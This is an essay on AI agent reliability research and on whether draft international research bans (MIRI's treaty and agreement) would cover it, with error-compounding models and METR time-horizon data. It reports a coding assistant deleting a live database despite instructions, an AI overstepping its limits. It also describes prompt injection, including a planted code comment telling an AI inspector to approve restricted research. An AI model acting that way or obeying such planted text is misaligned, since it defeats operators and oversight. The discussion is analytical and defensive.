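# Reliability research on AI agents and whether bans on capability research should cover it

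## Reliability, autonomy and the idea of restricted research

Reliability research on AI agents aims to make them fail less often and more predictably. Researchers try to stop language models from inventing facts, make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, and get agents to follow instructions every time instead of most of the time. The field usually calls this safety research. But an agent that rarely makes mistakes can also work unsupervised, which may be worth more to its owner than the ability to do harder tasks. Some recent proposals would ban or closely monitor research that makes AI more capable, and anyone drafting such a rule has to decide whether it should cover reliability work.

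An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. For example, an agent can find a flight, pay for it and put it in the calendar, while a chatbot only answers questions about flights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also includes working with "little to no human oversight" in its definition. It is clearer to treat oversight separately, because the same agent can run with a person approving every purchase or overnight with nobody watching. Autonomy here means how much an agent does without a person approving or checking each step.

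### Capability and reliability

Suppose the hardest task each of two agents can do is a software repair that takes a skilled engineer a day. The first agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts and the second in 99%. They have the same capability, meaning what a system can do at its best, but very different reliability, meaning how consistently and predictably a system does what it can do. An engineer who receives the first agent's repairs has to check all of them, because two in five are wrong and there is no way to tell which without checking. An engineer who receives the second agent's repairs might check only a sample, or none.

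Much of the debate about AI progress uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent's time horizon depends on the success rate chosen. The one-day repair is within both agents' time horizons at 50%, but only within the second agent's at 90%.

A success rate is still a crude measure of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering and splits reliability into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where "safety" means only that failures do limited damage. It measures consistency of outcomes by running each task several times, taking the share of successes *p*, computing (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. On the one-day repair, the 60%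 agent scores 0.04 and the 99% agent 0.96. An agent that fails every attempt gets the maximum score of 1, because its outcome never varies.

That last result is deliberate. Two agents may each succeed on 90% of tasks, with one always failing on the same kind of task and the other failing at random. The first agent's owner can give those tasks to a person, while the second agent's owner has to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the study, that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails and reliability concerns the nature of its failures. By these definitions, a weak system can be highly reliable within its limits and a strong one can be erratic. Only measurement can show whether accuracy and reliability rise together in practice.

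### What the research works on

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. It misleads a chatbot's reader, but an agent can act on it, for example by inventing an account number and sending a refund to that account.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that when a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. But calibration alone does not show where the errors are. The 60% agent would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 60% confidence after every repair, but its owner would not know which repairs to check. To be useful for this, the agent's confidence has to be higher on successes than on failures, a property that Rabanser and colleagues measure separately and call discrimination.

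An agent abstains when it declines to answer or act, or hands the decision to a person, because its confidence is too low. Abstention uses calibration. Some aviation and nuclear systems similarly switch to a safe mode when uncertainty passes a threshold. An agent that abstains too readily saves its owner little work.

Instruction-following means doing what the user or operator asked, including not touching what they said to leave alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

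Robustness is how well an agent performs when its inputs, tools or surroundings change, whether by accident or through a deliberate attack. An agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan". An attacker may hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection.

### Why researchers file this work under safety

Hendrycks and colleagues divided machine-learning safety into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving systems the goals people want them to have) and external safety (risks from the institutions and networks around a system). They treated robustness as a separate problem on the grounds that rare events and deliberate attacks cause the worst accidents. Their example was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and wiped out a trillion dollars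 of stock value in minutes.

They classify calibration, honesty and hallucination detection as part of monitoring. Human monitors need to know when to trust a system and when to override it, and if they cannot tell, they may defer to it too much and give up control. This is a good reason, but it assumes that somebody is watching. An employer can use the same confidence score that helps a monitor decide when to step in to decide when no monitor is needed.

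Hendrycks and colleagues were open about the link with use. They defined the field as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, and remarked that communities ask for bridges, not "safe bridges". Others found the overlap uncomfortable. By 2020 researchers were arguing about whether robustness work leads to earlier releases. *Is reducing AI hallucinations a capability or a safety feature?* (2023), written by an AI developer in May of that year, calls the dichotomy counterproductive because it suggests that safer AI must be less capable. That is reasonable advice for developers, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to classify a project as one or the other.

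Current usage has changed little, except that the commercial value of reliability research is now stated openly. The 2026 Singapore Consensus limits itself to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", including truthfulness, resistance to attack and the safer design of agents. But it also describes concerns about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, and progress on them as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

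The same document warns that risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that systems with all three are the hardest to align or control. One remedy it proposes is limiting what agents can do in the world. So it recommends both research that would let agents work alone more often and research that would stop them doing too much alone. These goals are compatible, but the label "safety research" does not show whether a project would increase or reduce agents' autonomy.

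A reliable agent is not necessarily safe in the wider sense. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended. They also warn that people could use good reliability scores to justify premature deployment.

### From limits on computing power to limits on research

Proposals to halt or slow AI tend to start with computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Its detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs of more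 than 10²⁴ operations (the individual calculations a chip performs). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

Better algorithms make the thresholds less effective because they get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers could then train it without telling anyone. The parties could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it wrong in any case.

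How fast this happens is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates efficiency gains of between fourfold and eightfold a year from two generations of Llama models, with wide margins of error. At eightfold, the four years would shrink to just over two. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by contrast, suggests that the gains depend heavily on scale. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations, they may have been only twentyfold over a decade, against an earlier general estimate of 22,000-fold. It also attributes most of the gain to a couple of large changes, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this is right, the smooth threefold figure is a poor guide to any particular year, and a cap on large runs would itself reduce some of the gain.

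But it would probably not stop people from finding better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the computing power used for GPT-2, a model from 2019, or under a limit of eight high-end chips. The experiments that introduced the transformer took roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, 1/250 of the level at which monitoring would begin under the MIRI draft.

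Barnett counted only the experiments that published papers describe, so the research used more computing power than Barnett estimated. The catalogue also leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a finished base model behaves. This gap is significant here because developers do much of the teaching of honesty and helpfulness at that stage. Barnett notes that post-training has generally used much less computing power than the first stage, though this may change. If it still uses much less for reliability work, a cap on computing power would restrain that work even less than it restrains other research.

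Other kinds of limit have a similar loophole. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that this loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and to be honest, among other things. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises the problem as an incentive for laboratories under such a limit to get more out of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

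Drafters who set out to limit hardware therefore end up also defining restricted research, which an agreement bans or monitors because it would advance dangerous AI capabilities or defeat verification. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible.

### The argument for including reliability research

The case for treating reliability work as restricted research has four premises.

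1. Unreliability keeps agents under supervision. (Empirical.)
2. Reliability research removes that limit. (Empirical.)
3. Agents that work unsupervised are worth much more than agents that need checking. (Empirical.)
4. The ban exists to hold back AI that does valuable work unsupervised. (Depends on the purpose of the ban.)

If all four are true, reliability research advances the very thing the ban's drafters want to hold back.

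The first premise has fairly direct support. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the output. A customer-service agent has no such reviewer, so its mistakes reach the customer directly. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Other things also keep people in the loop. The plain-language account of the study lists unreliability as one of several barriers, along with human and organisational factors, so some supervision would probably remain even if the errors were eliminated.

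The second premise could fail if reliability research does not work, or if ordinary capability gains make agents accurate enough without it. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that ordinary gains will be enough. They think high-stakes work without supervision requires 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they do not think agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Even if they are wrong, a ban that stopped ordinary capability research would leave dedicated reliability work as the main route to unsupervised agents.

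The direction of the effect in the third premise is easy to accept, but its size is not known in advance. A deployment-enabling gain is an improvement that makes unsupervised use worthwhile without enabling the system to do harder tasks. The improvement from the 60% agent to the 99% agent is a pure example of this kind of gain.

No experiment can settle the fourth premise. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence while keeping today's safe applications, which would probably include a current model that books flights without mistakes. But they also want to stop before AI can automate AI research, and an agent that can run experiments for weeks without supervision is a step towards that, even if no single experiment is harder than before. They also mention mass unemployment among the other risks that a halt would reduce. A government that signed for that reason would have to care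 directly about the economic value of unsupervised agents.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, aim instead to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies use for it. They would rather count a harmless activity as capabilities work than let a harmful one through, but they leave room for exempting narrow safety work and narrow product development. Under their approach, a project to reduce hallucinations would be judged by whether it speeds up AI development, regardless of how much money it makes for its owner.

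A ban on artificial general intelligence would cover more, at least as the 2026 Singapore Consensus defines the term. Its definition is AI that does most cognitive work as well as people do, which implies that it is highly autonomous and can do most economically valuable remote work. An agent whose every result needs checking does not meet that definition, even if it can sometimes solve very hard tasks.

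## What the drafted research bans would cover

MIRI has produced two legal drafts of a ban on AI research. The first, a treaty, is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second, a revised version called an agreement, is in the report that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The drafts share a structure and many sentences, but Article VIII, which restricts research, differs between them in ways that determine whether much reliability work would be legal.

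### The treaty

The treaty's list of restricted research begins with improvements to "the methods used to create frontier models" that would raise either model capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". This item covers a project only if it improves those methods and the improvement would have one of those effects.

Article II defines the methods to include model designs, training algorithms, the selection and generation of training data, and post-training. It excludes anything that leaves a trained model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged, such as writing better prompts. So a new way of retraining an agent to make fewer mistakes meets the first condition, but software that catches the agent's mistakes from outside does not, even if it cuts errors by as much.

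The second condition is harder to apply because Article II does not define efficiency. An engineer would probably think of computing power, such as the number of operations per answer. An employer would think of labour, and would consider an agent whose work needs checking one time in fifty more efficient to use than one whose work always needs checking. The words "deployment, or use" fit both readings. Most reliability research falls outside the treaty on the engineer's reading, but nearly all reliability research that involves training falls inside it on the employer's. There is also no minimum improvement, so a method that makes use 1% more efficient counts as much as one that doubles efficiency.

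The rest of the list covers decentralised training, training on consumer hardware, better AI chips and ways of making them, and all research into AI "paradigms beyond machine learning". That last item could unintentionally restrict some reliability work. If a team developed a reasoning program based on hand-written logical rules to check an agent's output, the treaty would restrict the research whatever its effect, because hand-written rules are an old form of AI that involves no machine learning.

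Article VIII has no exemption for safety research, although another article lets governments voluntarily fund work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models). A new method for training honest agents could qualify for that funding and still be restricted under Article VIII.

### The agreement's narrow article and broad notes

Scher and colleagues rewrote Article VIII to cover only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. The item on training now covers methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems "toward superintelligent performance" or sharply cut the computing power needed to develop such systems.

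Each of these changes narrows the ban for reliability research. A gain in capability now counts only if it is significant and leads towards superintelligence. Efficiency now refers only to the computing power used in development, so an agent that saves its owner labour no longer counts. The article also permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks.

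The agreement's examples of exempt research include industrial automation. This counts against the fourth premise of the argument for including reliability research, that the ban exists to hold back AI that does valuable work unsupervised. Drafters with that aim would be unlikely to have exempted it. The agreement appears to allow AI that works unsupervised within a single industry and to restrict general systems approaching superintelligence.

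A government could still argue that halving an agent's error rate on month-long tasks is a material advance. Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and executing a long plan takes reliability as well as intelligence. The argument is weak for an agent that handles invoices, because making it dependable does not make it superhuman. It would be much stronger for a model that already outperformed people at most things and failed mainly by making simple mistakes.

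The notes to Article VIII are far broader than the article itself. According to the notes, the agreement restricts research that advances "AI capabilities or performance", and the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train. That includes advances in the algorithms for pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model).

The article and the notes differ substantially. The article covers methods that "would significantly" raise capabilities, while the notes cover research that "might" raise them at all. The article's item on algorithms covers training, while the notes add inference, much of which even the treaty leaves out. The word "performance" is especially awkward because a success rate measures performance. Raising an agent's success rate on the same repair job from 60% to 99% improves its performance but not its capability.

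The report's main text helps explain why the notes are so broad. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed for a given capability about sevenfold, which amounts to roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. They consider future methods that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) a major risk, partly because there might be little warning. They also hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that they may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". They may see no contradiction between the article, which protects other fields, and the notes, which describe what happens within AI. But reliability researchers work within AI, so the hope of sparing other fields does not help them.

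If the article and the notes conflict, the article should count for more, since the notes are only commentary. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, quotes the article's wording on training methods and describes research without the listed properties as explicitly permitted. That is some evidence that MIRI supports the narrow version, although a short summary would probably have left out the notes anyway.

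### Who decides, and what a restriction means

Under both drafts, the Research Controls division sorts restricted research into two categories, controlled and banned. The agreement calls the second category "prohibited". Controlled research can continue, but governments have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody may carry out, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. For example, if the division banned new methods of abstention training, a university lecturer could not teach them.

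Neither draft's Article VIII contains a criterion for choosing between the categories. The division interprets the boundary around restricted research and the boundary between controlled and banned research, and it can move either one in response to changing conditions or requests from researchers and governments. Scher and colleagues take American nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret by default, even if a private company produces it, and officials decide what to release. A government agency now makes the everyday decisions about where the boundary lies. The wording of Article VIII is therefore a starting point, and what the bans cover will depend heavily on who controls the division.

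The draft treaty creates a council of 15 countries that decides most matters by majority vote. The draft agreement's council initially has two members, the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. Under both drafts, the head of the technical body can immediately change which research is restricted if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

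If a new error-checking method suddenly let agents run AI experiments for weeks, the head of the technical body could restrict it the same day. Under the agreement, keeping the restriction for a second month would require the consent of both the US and Chinese governments. Either government could also block a general exemption for reliability research.

Researchers whose work stayed legal would probably still face inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) classes organisations as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles restricted research or if they have the relevant expertise and resources. The large AI companies, which do much of the reliability research, would be classed as high-risk. Scher lists 28 ways of checking compliance, including resident auditors, monitoring software on employees' devices, and review of controlled research before it starts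 and before publication. Scher deliberately leaves open which research an agreement should restrict.

That omission leaves the boundary vague, which would deter people from legal research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and stigma would cut forbidden frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Someone who could not tell whether calibration research was legal, and who might go to prison for guessing wrong, would also have good reason to work on something else.

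Both drafts also require governments to set up secure channels for reporting discoveries that turn out to meet the conditions for restricted research. A reliability team could need such a channel if its method for reducing errors also enabled the model to solve harder problems, because a legal project would then have produced a restricted result.

### Five example projects

Five projects show how the wording works in practice. Each starts from a general-purpose model that existed before the ban.

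- Project A, abstention training: a team trains a model that receives no other upgrade to decline tasks it would probably get wrong.
- Project B, confidence scores: a separate program estimates how likely each of the agent's steps is to be right, and sends the doubtful ones to a person.
- Project C, resistance to planted instructions: a team trains the model to ignore commands that attackers hide in web pages.
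- Project D, check and retry: software around the model checks each step of a long run and repeats the steps that failed.
- Project E, hospital billing: a team tunes the model until it handles hospital bills dependably.

We assume that every team is developing a new method. The items on training methods would not cover a team that only applied a published method, because it would not be improving any method, but the limits on training runs would still apply.

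| Project | If Anyone Builds It: treaty, Article VIII | Scher and colleagues: agreement, Article VIII | Scher and colleagues: notes on Article VIII |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Abstention training | Covered if "efficiency" includes saved labour | Not covered | Possibly covered, as "performance" |
| B. Confidence scores | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| C. Resistance to planted instructions | Covered if "efficiency" includes saved labour | Not covered | Possibly covered, as "performance" |
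| D. Check and retry | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered, as an advance in inference |
| E. Hospital billing | Covered if "efficiency" includes saved labour | Not covered, and encouraged | Probably not covered, unless the method is general |

Whether a ban covers abstention training (A) can depend on how "efficiency" is read. The retrained model can do nothing new and may finish fewer tasks than before, but its owner has less to check, which is more efficient use on the employer's reading. The agreement's article does not cover the project because the training neither moves the model towards superintelligence nor makes such systems cheaper to develop.

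Resistance to planted instructions (C) gets the same result under the treaty, mainly because of the word "deployment". An agent that ignores hidden commands can read the open web without supervision. But restricting this research could weaken enforcement of the ban itself. One method in Scher's catalogue uses AI systems to screen a laboratory's code for restricted research, and Scher notes that it is difficult to ensure nobody can manipulate the reviewing AI. A laboratory hiding such research could insert a comment in its code that tells the AI to approve it. Project C works on this weakness, so inspectors would want it to continue, at least as controlled research.

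The treaty would not cover confidence scores (B) or check and retry (D), because neither changes the model's parameters. Exempting confidence scores is fairly harmless, since a person still handles the doubtful steps. The exemption matters more for check and retry, which removes that person from the process. Because errors accumulate over a long run, check and retry could do more for unsupervised work than any of the other four projects.

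One practical reason for the exemption is that inspectors would struggle to find this work, because a team can write and test checking software with very few chips and no training run. Scher knows of no way to reliably detect even all clusters of about eight high-end chips, which researchers used to develop many past innovations.

The exemption also has a gap, because the same software could be legal while it supervises the agent but restricted once its output is used for training. If the team behind check and retry saves the corrected runs and trains the model on them, it is generating training data, which is one of the methods the treaty lists. Confidence scores have a similar problem if the team trains the agent to produce the scores itself.

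Check and retry is the hardest project to classify under the agreement. The item on algorithms covers only training methods. But the article introduces its list with the word "includes", so the list may not be complete, and the division could still apply the opening test of a material advance towards superintelligence. An agent that got through weeks of AI experiments by retrying would be an obvious candidate for meeting that test, since the agreement is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. The notes leave much less doubt because they name inference algorithms directly.

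The two articles differ most clearly on hospital billing (E). Article VIII of the treaty makes no exception for applications. The treaty's exceptions for fields such as medical technology are in Article IV and concern the size of training runs, not research into methods. The agreement encourages application-specific work, provided it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

That condition is hard to apply when a project has a narrow purpose but a general result. Suppose the billing team finds a way to make the model follow several hundred pages of payment rules without skipping any. The method would probably work for tax law and insurance claims too, and the agreement doesn't specify whether the project's purpose or its result should count.

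### Training rules that apply to legal research

The agreement is narrower than the treaty on research but stricter on training. Training runs above 10²² operations may use only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve each run in writing. The treaty has no such list, and it allows a run of that size to go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can give itself more time.

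A new technique will not be on the whitelist when its inventors first want to use it. A better method of abstention training could therefore be legal to study but prohibited in a larger run until the technical body approved it. For reliability research that involves training, the whitelist may matter more than Article VIII.

Many projects would be too small for the whitelist to affect them. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each therefore takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/200 of the level at which the whitelist applies. Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks takes far more computation, because the model has to attempt each task many times, so these projects are the most likely to need approval. Both drafts also prohibit post-training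 runs above 10²³ operations, and they count any further training of a model from before the ban as post-training.

Both drafts allow exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe. Safety evaluations test a model without changing it, so that exception would not cover training. Reliability training would have to qualify as one of the other safe activities, which would again leave the decision to officials and the governments above them.

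### Other proposals and the current position

More recent work on such agreements has not made the boundary clearer. Scher mentions frontier research, general-purpose capabilities research and possibly chip design as targets, but does not define them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which examines how an agreement might end, observes that broad restrictions give up some of the benefits of AI, and that most proposals therefore plan for an eventual end. A ban that covered reliability research would directly give up some of those benefits, because existing models would keep making mistakes that researchers might have learned to prevent.

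Neither MIRI draft uses autonomy as a test for restricting research, although autonomy is central to the physicist Anthony Aguirre's definition of dangerous AI. An official who wanted to restrict check and retry because it removes people from the process would instead have to argue that it improves capabilities or efficiency.

No government has adopted either draft. The treaty's drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and they call many of their numbers guesses. Scher and colleagues repeated in the conference proceedings version of their report, in July 2026, that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

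MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. In the path it considers plausible, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its own chips and research. They then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Restrictions on research come only after the two countries have negotiated limits on training and tested ways of verifying them together. The wording of Article VIII could change a good deal before then.

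The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not legally require anyone to stop a line of research.

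## How error rates limit unsupervised work in theory

The case for including reliability work in a research ban assumes that people supervise agents because agents make mistakes. Two simple models quantify how mistakes limit unsupervised work. One predicts how far an agent gets before a mistake ruins its work. The other compares the cost of checking the work with the cost of letting mistakes through.

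### Compounding error

Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent of each other, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The agent then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the success rate *s* that the owner requires, and solving for *n*, gives the longest run the agent can manage:

*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

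If the owner accepts a 50% success rate for the whole run, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can run for about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can run for about 693. The second agent can run about ten times as long, though it would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps. When the error rate per step is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of steps the agent can run.

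| Steps right | Longest run at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

The rows also show how much a stricter reliability requirement reduces the number of steps an agent can attempt. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right can attempt 693 steps if half of its runs may fail, but only 10 if at most one run in a hundred may fail.

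In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula and used it to question the idea that AI progress is slowing down. Scores on short questions rise more slowly as they approach 100%, but small gains in single-step accuracy can still greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. For that length to keep doubling at regular intervals, single-step accuracy has to rise by less each time.

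They then tested how long models can stay accurate when the task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, the accuracy of even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each step right would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

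Models that reason before answering did much better. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent, GPT-5 would make one mistake in about 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in about 1,940. Those per-step accuracies, 99.99% and 99.95%, are too close to distinguish with a test of a few hundred single steps.

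All of these models are from 2025, so the numbers are out of date, but the arithmetic behind them still holds. Sinha and colleagues also point out that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and more than one plan may be correct.

### Half-lives

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses time instead. In its model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a skilled person would need for the task. The agent's success rate therefore declines exponentially with the length of the task, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

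The horizon at any other success rate *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(0.5) times the half-life. This multiplier is 0.32 for an 80% success rate, 0.15 for 90%, 0.015 for 99% and 0.0014 for 99.9%. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours could do tasks of almost four hours at 80%, but only about ten minutes at 99%.

Ord also calculated how far the stricter horizons lag behind the 50% horizon, assuming that all horizons double every seven months. The 80% horizon reaches a given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon reaches it about four years after. If horizons doubled every four months instead, the four-year lag would be about two years.

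The half-life model makes capability and reliability hard to distinguish, because lowering an agent's error rate always lengthens the tasks it can do. The two agents that succeed on 60% and 99% of one-day software repairs have the same capability by definition, but under this model the 60% agent would have a 50% horizon of about 1.4 days and the 99% agent one of 69 days. Anyone who measured capability by the 50% horizon would count that difference as a very large capability gain.

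A pure deployment-enabling gain therefore needs an agent that is nearly perfect up to some level of difficulty and almost always fails beyond it. Both this kind of agent and the kind whose errors compound steadily seem to exist. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) fitted curves to 10,664 agent runs, and steady compounding fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight showed a threshold or a cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect until the task reached a critical length. The type of task affected the steepness of the decline almost as much as the choice of model did.

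### What METR has measured

Most of the evidence on time horizons comes from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on most of the tasks, runs each agent about six times on every task, fits a curve to the success rates and reads the horizons off it.

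The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord was writing, the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Later ratios are lower. METR gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post citing METR's report on the model, gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covers the leading models of February and March 2026, including unreleased ones.

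| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Best public models, early 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1.5 hours | 0.13 |
| Companies' internal models, early 2026 | 16 hours or more | 3 to 4 hours | 0.25 or less |

The 2026 figures are very uncertain. The range for the public models' 50% horizon was 5 to 61 hours, and the low end would give a ratio of 0.30, close to Ord's prediction. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the newest models have nearly exhausted the test, so it no longer separates levels of ability well. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities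 are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Still, the measured ratios are consistently below 0.32. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), METR's original paper, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and Metavert puts the range for later models at four to ten. Mistakes in timing the human experts probably don't explain this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic timing error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but such an error should move both horizons together and leave their ratio about the same.

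A more likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Across the whole set, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, even though its failure rate is constant within each task. Ord anticipated this effect in a footnote, and such differences appear in METR's data. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

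So a 50% success rate doesn't mean that every task has a 50% chance of success. An owner who knew which third of the tasks GPT-5 always gets right could hand those over without any improvement in the model. The time a task takes a human is also only a rough guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within this range, so a small improvement could have changed it a lot.

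The gap looks wider in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with extrapolations of METR's results. The extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. When Naam matched the models more closely, the gaps shrank to factors of 33 and 41. If OpenAI's agents have a 50% horizon of nearly three hours, as the 46% figure suggests,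 and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about 0.07.

Some of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as given, an objection that Naam discusses. Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the possible tasks share a single half-life, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon then falls from 0.32 to 0.11. Clearer instructions might help with the impossible tasks, but making agents more reliable would not.

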